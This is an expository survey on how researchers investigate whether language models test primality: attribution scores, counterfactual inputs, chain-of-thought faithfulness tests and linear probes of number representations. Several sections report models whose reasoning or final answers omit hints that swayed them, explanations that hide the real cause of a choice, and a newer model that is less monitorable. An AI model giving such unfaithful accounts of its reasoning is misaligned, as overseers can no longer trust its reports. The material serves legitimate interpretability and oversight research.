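Sometimes there may be no simple rule to find. The Möbius function is 0 for numbers that are not squarefree. For the others, it is 1 if the number of prime factors is even and −1 if it is odd. Lowry-Duda's models could not distinguish 1 from −1. Pozdnyakov (2026), in *On (Not) Learning the Möbius Function*, has since proved that several standard methods should fail at this. One of his results covers fully connected networks (every unit in a layer feeds every unit in the next) whose inputs are either remainders or digits in a prime base.

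As the input gets longer, the chance that training makes such a network noticeably better than always answering 0 shrinks towards zero, unless the amount or precision of training grows faster than any fixed power of the input's length. The proof does not cover every transformer, because transformers can learn their own representations of the tokens, but Pozdnyakov expects them to fail too. Primality is an easier target, because the last digit and the small divisors already reveal a lot about whether a number is prime.

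### When two rules agree on every number tested

More data does not help to tell two rules apart if they give the same answer for every number in the test. For example, *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* asked models to pick a random number. For numbers up to 30, the median chat model gave each prime about 2.1 times as much probability as each odd composite. The comparison left out multiples of 5, the two ends of the range and each model's favourite number. Up to 100, the ratio was about 1.5. Models that had not been tuned to follow instructions showed almost no difference.

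Nearly all of those composites are multiples of 3, so avoiding multiples of 3 would produce much the same ratios as preferring primes. That explanation is plausible, since the psychologists Kubovy and Psotka suggested that people who want a digit to look random rule out 3, 6 and 9, among others. The table shows how many numbers of each type fall in three ranges, and what the two explanations predict for them.

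| Numbers | Up to 30 | Up to 100 | Up to 1,000 | If models prefer primes | If models avoid multiples of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primes from 7 up | 7 | 22 | 165 | more probable | more probable |
| Odd multiples of 3 above 3, except multiples of 5 | 3 | 13 | 133 | less probable | less probable |
| Composites with no factor of 2, 3 or 5 | 0 | 3 | 100 | less probable | more probable |

Only the numbers in the bottom row can separate the two explanations. Stopping at 300 would give 20 of them, but half are multiples of 7, so a model that avoided multiples of 7 could cause the same confusion. Going up to 1,000 gives 100, of which 63 are not multiples of 7, so that range should be enough if the models spread their choices. One model, gemma-3-4b-it, picked 17 with near certainty when asked for a number up to 30, and choices that concentrated give almost no information about the other numbers.

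Researchers can also invent inputs that break a single regularity. *Testing Transformer Learnability on the Arithmetic Sequence of Rooted Trees* (Breccia, Gerace and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained on the whole numbers in order, each written as a word that encodes its prime factorization. To check that the model had learned more than token frequencies, the researchers gave it random text with the same frequencies. They also gave it sequences with more than three squarefree numbers in a row, which can't happen because one of any four consecutive numbers is a multiple of 4. The model's probabilities distinguished the real text from both kinds of fake.

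### Giving each token a score

Another approach starts from one question and gives each of its tokens a score for how much it contributed to the answer. Researchers call this attribution. Shapley values, which come from game theory, are one of the standard ways of doing it. Let $N$ be the set of tokens, and let $v(S)$ be the model's average output when the tokens in $S$ stay in place and random ones replace the rest. The Shapley value of token $i$ is its average effect over all the orders in which one could put the original tokens back:

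$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

The tokens' values add up to $v(N)-v(\varnothing)$, the difference between the output for the actual question and the average output for random questions.

Suppose that a model correctly outputs 1 for two-digit multiples of 3 and 0 for other numbers, and that we want to explain its output of 1 for 57. We treat each digit as a token and draw the replacements from 1 to 9. With both digits random, the average output is 1/3. Keeping the 5 leaves it at 1/3, since three of the nine possible numbers (51, 54 and 57) are multiples of 3. Keeping only the 7 also gives 1/3, because of 27, 57 and 87. With both digits in place, the output is 1. The Shapley value of the 5 is therefore

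$$\phi_5=\tfrac12\bigl[v(\{5\})-v(\varnothing)\bigr]+\tfrac12\bigl[v(\{5,7\})-v(\{7\})\bigr]=\tfrac12\cdot 0+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac23=\tfrac13$$

and the 7 gets 1/3 as well. This correctly shows that both digits mattered and mattered equally. It does not show that the model added them up, or that neither digit is any use without the other. The score of 1/3 is the average of two very different effects, 0 when the other digit is random and 2/3 when it is in place. A method that only put digits back one at a time would give both a score of 0, and one that only removed them one at a time would give both 2/3.

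The scores also depend on which replacements are allowed. If the units digit could also be 0, the 5 would get 0.317 and the 7 would get 0.35, even though the model and the question are the same.

Exact Shapley values take a lot of computation, because a question with 20 tokens has about a million subsets, so researchers usually estimate them from a sample. Gradients take less. They measure how much the output would change if a token's vector shifted very slightly, and a single backward calculation through the network gives them for all tokens at once. But no token is a tiny step away from "7", so gradients may not show how the output changes when the 7 becomes an 8, which is what matters for divisibility. LIME, another widely used method, alters the prompt many times and fits a simple weighted sum to the results.

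All of these methods score tokens, and a single token can carry several properties of the input. If the tokenizer splits 17077 into 170 and 77, the token 77 contains the last digit and contributes to the digit sum. A high score for 77 would be consistent with a model that checks the last digit, one that uses the digit sum to test for divisibility by 3, and one that has memorised the whole number.

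### Tracing a wrong answer to part of the question

Usually, attribution scores apply only to the exact prompt. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate*, which traced a wrong answer about 10463 to the chunks 104, 63 and "prime", looks instead for tokens that bring back the same false statement in other prompts. It measures the association between a group of tokens and a statement as

$$\Psi=\log\frac{P(\text{statement appears}\mid\text{tokens are in the prompt})}{P(\text{statement appears})}$$

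To estimate this, the researchers made 512 variants of each prompt by replacing random tokens with similar ones. They then built up the group one token at a time, keeping the 20 best candidates at each step. To test the result, they kept half the original tokens, filled the gaps in four ways (one with random tokens), and counted how often the false statement returned.

For questions about primes, the tokens this method chose reproduced the false statement in 70.4% of cases with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Tokens chosen by the model's attention did so in 39.3% of cases, those chosen by a gradient-based version of Shapley values in 21.3%, and those chosen by LIME in 18.1%. With the much smaller Olmo-7B, the new method led the best alternative by only 29.4% to 25.3%. The comparison favours the new method because it searches for tokens that reproduce the statement, while the others were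 designed to explain a single prompt. Still, 70.4% is a high rate when half of the prompt has changed, so the rest of the wording probably mattered little.

For Olmo, whose training data is public, the researchers also checked how often the chosen tokens and the false statement occurred together in training documents. Across all the question types they studied, this frequency correlated fairly well (0.72) with how often the statement came back. Some wrong answers may come from associations in the training text rather than from faulty arithmetic.

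The trace does not show what the model did with 104 and 63. The factors it offered, 103 × 101, are those of 10403, so it may have confused 10463 with that similar-looking number. Testing this would require changing the number while keeping the words around it the same. If the model also offered 103 × 101 for 10457 and 10459, which are prime too, this explanation would be much more plausible.

### Objections to attribution

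Many researchers doubt that attribution scores explain much. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues replaced the trained weights of image classifiers with random ones. This ought to completely change an explanation of what a network has learned. Plain gradients passed this test, but the explanations from some popular methods hardly changed. Yona and Greenfeld replied in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) that some of these results could be due to the tasks used in the experiments rather than the methods.

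*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau et al., 2024) makes a more general objection. It considers methods, such as Shapley values, whose scores add up to the change in a model's output and whose scores for a sum of models equal the sum of the scores for each model. It proves that, for reasonably flexible models, such scores can be no better than random guessing at predicting how a model will respond when its input changes.

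For example, a second model could add the tens digit to twice the units digit and answer "yes" if the sum leaves a remainder of 1 after division by 3. For 57 the sum is 19, so this model answers "yes", and each digit again has a Shapley value of 1/3 for the same reasons as before. For 75 the sum is 17, which leaves a remainder of 2, so this model answers "no" where the first one answers "yes". Nobody could have predicted this difference from the scores for 57, because they are the same for both models.

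Shapley values were only meant to divide up the credit for one output, which they did correctly for both models, so they are poorly suited to finding a rule. Bilodeau and colleagues suggest deciding exactly what one wants to know about the model and then querying it repeatedly, which can work better than a complicated attribution method. For primality, that means going back to changing the number and checking the model's answer.

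Attention weights, which show how much each position draws on each other position, are also an unreliable guide to which inputs affect the answer. Konda (2026), in *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic*, compared them with the effect of copying activations between runs. His model received 128 numbers describing an elliptic curve of the form $y^2=x^3+ax+b$. In one part of the model, position 11 got more attention than any other position he listed, but it was not among the ten with the largest effect on the answer. Position 31 had the largest effect and got almost no attention. One could correctly infer from the weights that prime positions mattered more than composite ones, but not which primes mattered most.

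### A rule that fits may not be the rule in use

It is easier to show from outputs that a model is not using a rule than to show that it is. *Decision trees, Frobenius traces, and Weierstrass coefficients of elliptic curves* (2026) describes a small transformer that predicts coefficients in the equations of elliptic curves. An exact formula for one of these coefficients would give 100% accuracy, but the model fell well short of that, so it was not applying the formula correctly.

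A good fit between a rule and the outputs is harder to interpret. Charton writes that his experiments reveal the algorithms his models implement, and suggests that the models compare the last digits with lists of possible endings. He adds that they learn only those divisors for which the last two digits are enough. This explanation fits his results for bases 210 and 420, but not for base 10, where the model recognised a greatest common divisor of 16, because whether 16 divides a decimal number depends on its last four digits. His three rules still predict the base-10 answers almost perfectly, but his explanation of how the model reaches those answers needs correcting, and the outputs alone are not enough to determine what should replace it.

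Babei, Shah and Kebe (2026), in *Twist Class Redundancy Drives the Prediction of Traces of Frobenius*, ran into this limit with their own rule. For each prime $p$, an elliptic curve has a whole number called its trace, which depends on how many solutions the curve's equation has when numbers are replaced by their remainders after division by $p$. Earlier researchers had trained transformers to predict a missing trace from the others, with some success. Babei and colleagues noticed that the data contained many families of related curves whose traces differ at most in sign at almost every prime. They wrote a program that finds a relative of the curve in the training data, copies the size of the relative's trace at the same prime and works out the sign from past patterns.

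The program scored about 0.79 for most primes, on a scale where 0 means no relation to the truth and 1 means perfect prediction. The transformers had scored at most 0.6. Looking up relatives is therefore enough to do well on this data. But the transformers made more mistakes, so they cannot have been doing exactly what the program did. They may have used a weaker version of the lookup or something else, and Babei and colleagues say they cannot observe which.

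Konda was able to go further because he looked inside his model. Its task was to decide whether a curve has rank 0 or rank 1, where the rank is a measure of how many solutions in fractions the curve has. He first used outputs to exclude the lookup explanation. The model was right about 98.9% of test curves that had no relatives in the training data, while a rule that looked up relatives got 50.4% on the curves that did have them. He then examined the neuron that best separated the two ranks and found that it gave the trace at each prime $p$ a weight close to

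$$w_p=\frac{\log p}{p\,\log B}$$

where $B$ is the upper limit on the primes. These are the weights in the Mestre-Nagao sum, a formula that number theorists use to estimate the rank. The order of the two sets of weights was almost identical, with a rank correlation of 0.997.

Other researchers had already reported, in *Murmurations, Mestre-Nagao Sums, and Convolutional Neural Networks for Elliptic Curves* (2026), that this formula influences such predictions in a different type of network. But looking at outputs alone would not have shown that the formula was part of Konda's model. Given one curve of each rank, the formula picks out the right one about 95% of the time, while the model did so at least 99.9% of the time. Someone who compared only their answers could reasonably have concluded that the model used a different method.

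## Ask the model for its reasons

Konda's model could output only a rank, so he had to look inside it to learn more. A chat model can also be asked why it called 17077 prime, and it will almost always give a fluent, specific reply. That reply is a faithful explanation if it reports what actually produced the answer, which depends partly on whether the model wrote it before or after the answer.

### Reasons written after the answer

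Early chat models usually gave the answer first. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 and ChatGPT (then running GPT-3.5) whether each of 500 random primes between 1,000 and 20,000 was prime, using the same primes that Chen and colleagues later used. They also asked 500 yes-or-no questions about US senators and 500 about flight connections. Across the three sets, GPT-4 began its response with "Yes" or "No" 95.67% of the time, and ChatGPT did so 98.40% of the time.

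GPT-4 wrongly answered "No" for 374 of the 500 primes, and ChatGPT for 339. Both models followed every wrong answer with a justification, usually a factorization, which must be false for a prime. GPT-4 wrote that 10733 is 3 × 3577 (actually 10731), that 9677 is 13 × 745 (9685), and that 9791 is 13 × 751 (9763), and none of these products has the right last digit.

The researchers then opened a new conversation and asked the same model about each factor, for example "Is 10733 divisible by 3?". GPT-4 rejected its own factorization in 346 of the 374 cases (92.5%), and averaged 87% across the three sets of questions. Zhang and colleagues call this snowballing. Once the model has written "No", it continues with text that fits "No", including claims it rejects when asked about them separately. ChatGPT rejected only 36.9% of its false factorizations, so many of its mistakes may come from poor division.

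The rejection rates are hard to interpret without a control. All the factors were false, so a model that said "No" to every divisibility question would have rejected 100% of them. Asking about true factors as well, such as whether 3 divides 4323, would show how much of GPT-4's 92.5% came from checking the number.

In March 2023, GPT-4 scored 59.6% when it answered immediately. If it recognised 25.2% of the primes, as it did in Zhang and colleagues' tests, it must have recognised about 94% of the composites. This estimate is rough because the prompts differed, but it suggests that GPT-4 tended to answer "No" when it answered immediately and "Yes" when it reasoned first.

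A reason that comes after the answer cannot have caused it. The model writes one token at a time, using only the question and the tokens it has already written. It therefore computes the probability of a response in this order:

$$p(\text{answer, reason}\mid\text{question})=p(\text{answer}\mid\text{question})\times p(\text{reason}\mid\text{question, answer})$$

When the model chose "No" for 10733, the text "3 × 3577" did not exist yet.

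The model's stated reason could still be accurate. A model that says "No" to 9175 may have detected the final 5. Attention lets later forward passes draw on activations from earlier positions, so information about what caused the answer may be available when the model writes its reason. But the model could also write a plausible reason from just the question and the word "No". To see how much the reason depends on that word, a researcher can start the response with "Yes" and let the model continue. If it now explains that 10733 has no divisors other than 1 and itself, the original explanation was probably just a continuation of "No".

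Zhang and colleagues argue that the models had little chance of answering correctly straight away, because a transformer cannot test primality in a single forward pass. Their argument relies on unproven conjectures in complexity theory and, as they note, applies only to numbers above some level of difficulty. The primes below 20,000 are few enough for a large model to memorise, so the argument doesn't rule out correct immediate answers in this range.

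### Reasons written before the answer

Reasoning written before the final "Yes" or "No" can affect that answer, but it does not always explain it. GPT-4's response about 19997 lists the primes to check but contains no divisions, so any checking must have happened inside forward passes that the text does not describe. The list may still have helped, since even irrelevant text before an answer can raise accuracy.

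The response about 4323, which Chen and colleagues print in full, looks more thorough. It has 17 lines of division, one for each prime from 3 to 61. In every line the model claims there is a remainder, which is false for 3 and 11. Ignoring the fractional part, 16 of the 17 quotients are correct, including 1441 for 3 and 393 for 11. (The exception is 23, where the model wrote 188 instead of 187.) GPT-4 was better at finding quotients than at saying whether there was a remainder, which is all that matters for primality.

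Here too, each line begins with its conclusion, so "4323 is not divisible by 3" comes before the quotient 1441. Because the written division comes after the conclusion, it cannot have caused it, just as 3 × 3577 cannot have caused the "No" for 10733. Reasoning before the final answer can consist of many small answers, each followed by its justification.

This makes it risky to infer which features a model uses from the reasoning it writes. In its response about 9241, GPT-4 wrote that the number is not divisible by 3 and added in brackets that its digits add up to 16. The sum is correct and seems to show which input property the model used, but it again comes after the conclusion. In the more detailed of its two runs on 19997, GPT-4 wrote each quotient before "not divisible", so the written quotients could have influenced the conclusions.

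### Changing a written step

A researcher can find out whether a written step matters by changing it and letting the model continue. In the response about 4323, one could replace the first line of division with "4323 is divisible by 3 (4323 / 3 = 1441 exactly)" and delete everything after it. If the model goes on to answer "No", the wording of that line affects the answer. With $q$ for the question, $c$ for the original reasoning and $c'$ for the altered version, the size of the effect is

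$$\Delta=\bigl[s_{\text{Yes}}-s_{\text{No}}\bigr](q,c)-\bigl[s_{\text{Yes}}-s_{\text{No}}\bigr](q,c')$$

where the scores are those at the point where the model gives its final answer. It is important to delete the old conclusion as well, because a model that can still read "it is a prime number" may just copy it.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes earlier work in which Lanham and colleagues tested how much the answers of Claude models depended on their reasoning. They cut the reasoning short, added mistakes to it and paraphrased it. The dependence varied substantially from task to task, so results for other subjects are a poor guide to questions about primality.

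If the answer doesn't change, the reasoning may have been irrelevant, the model may have corrected the inserted mistake, or the remaining steps may have been enough to reach the same answer. For example, deleting the check for 7 from a response about a prime should make no difference even if the model relies on everything it writes. A changed answer is easier to interpret because it shows that the step had an effect, but it doesn't explain why GPT-4 wrote "with a remainder" after 1441.

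### Causes that the reasoning leaves out

Changing the written steps cannot reveal a cause that the model never wrote down. To look for such omissions, researchers supply a cause themselves by asking a question twice, once without a hint and once with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and a faithful chain of thought should include the hint as a reason. For example, if a model correctly answers "No" when asked whether 17063 is prime, one could ask again and add that a mathematics professor thinks it is prime.

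*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Yanda Chen, Benton and colleagues, tested two models this way. Young reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged only 25% of the hints that had changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young extended the test to 12 reasoning models whose weights anyone can download, including DeepSeek-R1, using 498 multiple-choice questions on academic subjects and six types of hint. In the 10,276 cases where a model switched to the hinted answer, Young used a Claude model to judge whether the chain of thought acknowledged relying on the hint.

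By that measure, the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of cases overall, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's rate had little relation to its number of parameters. Young also scored the responses with a second method, which accepted any response containing certain key phrases and sent the rest to a panel of three other models. This gave 82.6% overall. The table shows both sets of results for the five types of hint that consisted of added text.

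| What the hint claimed | Acknowledged, according to the Claude judge | Acknowledged, according to the second method |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata lists this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer by unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

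The gap for the professor is probably large because models often mention the professor without giving the professor's opinion as their reason. Deciding whether the reasoning depended on a hint takes judgement, and judges disagree. DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in the earlier study and 74.8% in Young's. He attributes the increase to more explicit hints, possible changes to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. Some of the switches may also have been ordinary variation between runs, in which case it was accurate for the reasoning to omit the hint.

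The models disclosed much less in their final answers than in their reasoning. In a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts contained an acknowledgement, but only 28.6% of the answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young suggests that the models suppress the information, although a short final answer would leave out most of the reasoning anyway. Someone who reads only the answer will miss most of what the reasoning discloses. This is a practical problem with commercial models, because several companies show users a summary of the reasoning instead of the full text.

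The hint test works only if the hints change some answers. Mayne, Kang and colleagues think the test becomes less useful as models improve (*A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, 2026). They quote the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which Anthropic said it had no viable dedicated test of reasoning faithfulness. The hint test still works on the open models that Young studied, which switched to the hinted answer in 20% to 45% of runs, depending on the model.

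We also can't assume that newer models' reasoning is easier to follow. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, which roughly means that an observer is less able to detect what the model is doing from its reasoning and other output.

A model can easily repeat a hint such as a professor's opinion, because the hint is a sentence in the prompt. But it has to work out the properties that matter for primality, such as divisibility by 3, from the digits. A model could therefore disclose every hint and still give a false account of its arithmetic. For example, Claude's description of how it adds 36 and 59 does not match the calculation that Anthropic's researchers traced inside it.

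### Do self-explanations help predict answers?

A model's explanation can leave things out and still be useful. Mayne and colleagues measured usefulness by whether an explanation helps someone predict the model's answers to similar questions. They gave 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, yes-or-no questions from seven datasets, such as whether a patient described in the question has heart disease. Each model gave an answer and explained it. Five other models then predicted that model's answer for a similar case that differed in one or two details, first without the explanation and then with it.

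If the predictions are right a share $A_0$ of the time without the explanation and $A_1$ with it, the score is

$$\text{NSG}=\frac{A_1-A_0}{1-A_0}$$

Normalized simulatability gain (NSG) is the net share of wrong predictions that the explanations remove. If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, for example, the score is 30%. Mayne and colleagues found scores from 11% to 37%, so every model's explanations helped. They reached the same conclusion using the chain of thought instead of the explanations.

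Between 5% and 15% of the explanations, depending on the model, made the predictions worse by leading all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved, so its answer depended on gender, which the explanation hadn't mentioned.

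Mayne and colleagues also tested whether the models had any special knowledge of themselves. They replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. These replacement explanations scored 28% to 33%. The models' own explanations scored higher in every family, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. Any good model could therefore have supplied the information behind most of the benefit, with only a small part coming from something like self-knowledge.

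On primes, the test is useful only for numbers that the model gets wrong. If a model always answers correctly, a predictor that can do arithmetic can predict its answers without the explanation. An explanation of the model's wrong "Yes" for 17063 would help if it led people to also expect a wrong "Yes" for 17399, which is 127 × 137. A textbook description of trial division would lead them to expect "No".

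*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) found that a model's explanations helped both people and models predict its answers to similar questions, but how much they helped depended on how the researchers had altered the original questions. The explanations also made predictors less likely to assume that the model would repeat its first answer.

A researcher can also ask the model to choose the altered question. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) has models propose an edit that should reverse their own answer. It then checks whether the edit works, how small it is and whether it involves the evidence that people consider relevant. If asked to turn its "Yes" for 17077 into a "No", a model might propose 17078. That edit would be small and successful, but it would show only that the model recognises even numbers. Requiring an odd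 number that does not end in 5 would be more informative. If the model proposed 17079 because its digits add up to 24, and then called 17079 prime in a new conversation, its explanation would have failed.

### Training models to report on themselves

Some researchers have tried to create situations in which they know what a model should report. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, gave GPT-4o new preferences by fine-tuning it on the choices of 100 imaginary people. One example has Macbeth choosing between flats that differ in size, ceiling height and three other attributes. Each person had five random weights $\omega_i$, and chose the option with the larger total

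$$\sum_{i=1}^{5}\omega_i o_i$$

where $o_i$ is the option's value on attribute $i$. The training data contained the choices but never the weights.

The researchers used 5,000 new choices to estimate the weights the model had learned. In separate conversations, they asked it how heavily it was weighting each attribute. The correlation between the reported and estimated weights was 0.54. For the original GPT-4o, which had not learned these preferences, it was only 0.10, so common sense cannot explain much of the result. After further training on examples of correct reports, the correlation rose to 0.74 for people whose weights had not appeared in that training.

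This is good evidence that a model can report something true about its own decisions that it did not read anywhere. But a correlation of 0.54 means the reports account for only about 29% of the variation in the actual weights, which is too little to rely on a report about any single attribute. The questions also named the five attributes, whereas a model asked why it called 17077 prime has to identify the relevant properties itself. Plunkett and colleagues do not determine whether the model introspects or whether learning the preferences also taught it how to describe them.

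In a similar experiment, researchers could fine-tune a model to sort numbers by an arbitrary rule, such as whether the hundreds digit is odd, without stating the rule, and then ask the model what determines its answers. Because they chose the rule, they could compare the model's reply with the correct one.

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained models on the results of experiments. In one task, a copy of the open model Qwen3-8B had to say whether removing a hint would change the original model's answer to a multiple-choice question, and what the new answer would be. The trained copy was completely right 83.4% of the time, compared with 58.1% for a Llama model with the same training and 8.9% for untrained Qwen. The untrained model predicted a change in only 8.6% of cases, although about half the answers did change. In another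 task, the models had to predict the result of copying activations from one run into another. The trained Qwen copy got 64.0% right, the Llama model 54.1% and untrained Qwen 5.0%.

Li and colleagues see this as evidence that models have privileged access to their own workings. But the advantage may come from similarity rather than self-knowledge. In a third task, describing internal features of Llama-3.1-8B, the older Llama-3-8B did about as well as Llama-3.1-8B itself. They also found that the more similar two models' activations are, the better one can describe the other, which fits both explanations.

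Ordinary chat models may not have had this kind of training, and their reports may be closer to those of untrained Qwen. The training also uses the results of experiments, so someone has to run some of those first. Asking the model to predict how it would answer a changed question is of little use, because we can ask it the changed question directly. For example, we can replace 17077 with 17079 and see whether it still answers "Yes". Li and colleagues write that when the stakes are high, people must always check such reports with more rigorous techniques.

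### Treating the reason as a hypothesis

A model's explanation is most useful as a suggestion of what to test. Suppose it answers "No" when asked whether 17079 is prime, and explains that the digits add up to 24, a multiple of 3. If it decides this way, it should also answer "No" for 17097 and 71079, which have the same digits in a different order. It should do so in new conversations, with thinking switched off and no request for an explanation. If it calls either number prime, it does not apply the digit-sum rule reliably.

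If the model gets both right, along with many other multiples of 3, its explanation has passed a real test but may still be wrong. A model that tested for divisibility by 3 in some other way would give the same answers, and its explanation might well be the digit rule because that is the one in textbooks. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers have to look in the activations for signs of the digit sum or of the remainder after division by 3.

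## Check what the activations encode about a number

A model's activations for a single token are a long list of values, 2,048 per layer in some small models, and none is labeled "remainder after division by 3". To find out whether the activations encode that remainder, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a chosen property from the activations. If the probe predicts the property correctly for numbers that weren't in its training data, the activations carry some information about it.

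### How to train a probe

Suppose the property is divisibility by 3. The researcher puts a few thousand numbers into the same question, runs the model on each version and records the activations. Every layer produces a vector at every token position, so the researcher has to choose which ones to use. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) uses the last position of the prompt, where the model has processed the whole question but has not yet generated anything.

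A linear probe turns the chosen vector $h$ into a probability:

$$p(\text{divisible by 3}\mid h)=\sigma(w\cdot h+b),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The weights $w$ define a direction in the activations, and $b$ shifts the threshold. Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ to make the following quantity as small as possible, in the version that *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) uses:

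$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(y_i\mid h_i)+\alpha\lVert w\rVert^2$$

Here $y_i$ is the correct label for example $i$. The first term penalises wrong predictions and the second penalises large weights, which are often a sign that the probe is fitting chance patterns in the data.

A linear probe with 2,048 weights can usually fit any labels for 1,000 training examples, even random ones, so its accuracy on those examples is weak evidence of what the activations encode. Researchers therefore often split the examples into five groups, train the probe on four, test it on the fifth, and repeat until they have tested it on each group.

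The split must put each number in either the training set or the test set, but not both. If 17077 appears in both, even in different wordings, the probe can succeed by recognising it. To check for this, the researcher gives each number a random label, keeps that label wherever the number appears, and trains the probe again. If the probe still predicts the labels in the test set, it is recognising individual numbers. Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, ran a similar control on probes that identify a number from its embedding, the vector a model looks up for a token before the first layer. When they randomly swapped the embeddings between numbers, accuracy fell to zero.

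A probe can also pass that test without revealing anything the model learned. *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization* (2026) describes probes on networks that take numbers in base 8, where the last digit determines the remainders after division by 2, 4 and 8. The probes recovered these remainders perfectly from a network with random weights, and from the raw input. Probe results differed between the trained network and these baselines only for properties that combined several digits. Even an untrained network gives each token its own vector, so the probe only has to learn which vectors belong to which digits. For example, 17077 in the test set and 16977 in the training set may both end in the token 77, in which case the probe has already been trained on that token.

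Researchers prefer linear probes because they can compute very little on their own. A large neural network given the digits of a number could in principle learn to test for divisibility itself, and its success would then not be evidence about the language model.

### Digits, sizes and circles

A model can store the last digit of a number as a position on a circle. On a circle with period $T$, the number $n$ has the coordinates

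$$c_T(n)=\left(\cos\frac{2\pi n}{T},\ \sin\frac{2\pi n}{T}\right)$$

With a period of 10, adding 1 to a number moves it 36° around the circle, so adding 10 brings it back to where it started. The number 17 lands at 612°, or one full turn plus 252°, and 27 at 972°, or two full turns plus 252°. They share a point with 7, 17077 and every other whole number ending in 7. A linear probe can easily pick out this point. If $w$ is a vector of length 1 pointing towards 252°, then $w\cdot c_{10}(n)$ is 1 for numbers ending in 7 and at most 0.81 for all others, so a threshold of 0.9 separates them.

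This circle cannot help distinguish 17, which is prime, from 27, which is not. On a circle of period 3, 17 lands at 240°, while 27 lands at 0° with all the other multiples of 3.

There is good evidence that language models represent numbers digit by digit. *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (Levy and Geva, 2024) reports that wrong answers to arithmetic questions often differ from the right answer in individual digits instead of clustering around the right value. For example, if asked for 512 + 43, which is 555, a model that stored only an approximate quantity might answer 553 or 558. A model that handled the digits separately might answer 655, which is off by 100 but has only one wrong digit. The paper's probes and interventions support a code with a separate circle for each decimal digit.

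Models also encode a number's size. *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* (2024) reports probes that estimate its base-2 logarithm. But the logarithms of 17077 and 17079 differ by less than 0.0002, so an estimate of size would have to be very precise to help determine whether a number is prime. Kadlčík and colleagues note that the estimates from such probes correlate with the true value but rarely identify the exact number.

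They suspected that the low accuracy came from the probes, so they designed one that assumes embeddings represent numbers as a mixture of waves with different periods. They trained it on 95% of the numbers from 0 to 999 and tested whether it could identify each remaining number among all 1,000. It did so almost perfectly for most of the Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 models. The exception was OLMo 2 32B, whose embeddings show little of the wave pattern. That model still got only 0.05% of additions wrong, so a model can evidently do arithmetic without encoding numbers in a form this probe can decode.

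In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) compared eight models from the same three families and found that the 63 strongest wave frequencies in the number embeddings were the same in all eight. They chose 63 because it was the largest count with perfect agreement, which makes the result look a little neater than it is, but agreement was much lower for randomly chosen tokens. They also probed six models on numbers in recipes, medical codes and other ordinary text, and their best probes identified more than 90% of unseen numbers in most layers. Probes trained only on artificial arithmetic prompts did not transfer well to ordinary text, so a probe trained on bare sums may be unreliable on a question in English.

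A number such as 17077 adds a further difficulty because it takes up two or more tokens. Štefánik and colleagues could recover the previous chunk of a long number from Llama 3.2 1B's activations at the number's last token 99% of the time. So the model probably still has access to 170 at the token 77. TunedLens, a general-purpose tool that translates activations into likely output tokens, recovered the previous chunk at most half the time. Someone who used only that tool would have concluded that much of the information was missing.

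The model would still have to combine the chunks. For division by 3 this is fairly simple, because 170 and 77 each leave a remainder of 2, and these add up to 4, which leaves 1. For division by 7 the model would also have to account for the chunks' positions. Because the 170 stands for 17,000, the model would have to multiply its remainder, 2, by the remainder of 100, which is also 2, and then add the remainder of 77, which is 0. The result, 4, is the remainder of 17077.

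### Which remainders a probe can read

Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, trained linear probes to predict the remainders of numbers up to 999 from their embeddings. They report accuracy on a scale that corrects for guessing. If a probe is right a share $A$ of the time and there are $T$ equally common remainders, its score is

$$\kappa=\frac{A-1/T}{1-1/T}$$

so guessing scores 0 and perfect prediction scores 100%. The table gives their results for six of the models, which range from 124 million to 671 billion parameters.

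| Model | Divided by 2 | By 3 | By 5 | By 7 | By 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 99.4% | −3.5% | 98.5% | −9.4% | 99.9% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 100.0% | 34.3% | 99.7% | −7.1% | 99.8% |
| Mamba-2.8B | 99.8% | 99.4% | 99.9% | 5.7% | 99.9% |
| Falcon-Mamba-7B | 100.0% | 48.5% | 100.0% | −8.1% | 100.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 100.0% | 99.8% | 100.0% | −10.2% | 100.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100.0% | 98.8% | 99.8% | 84.4% | 99.9% |

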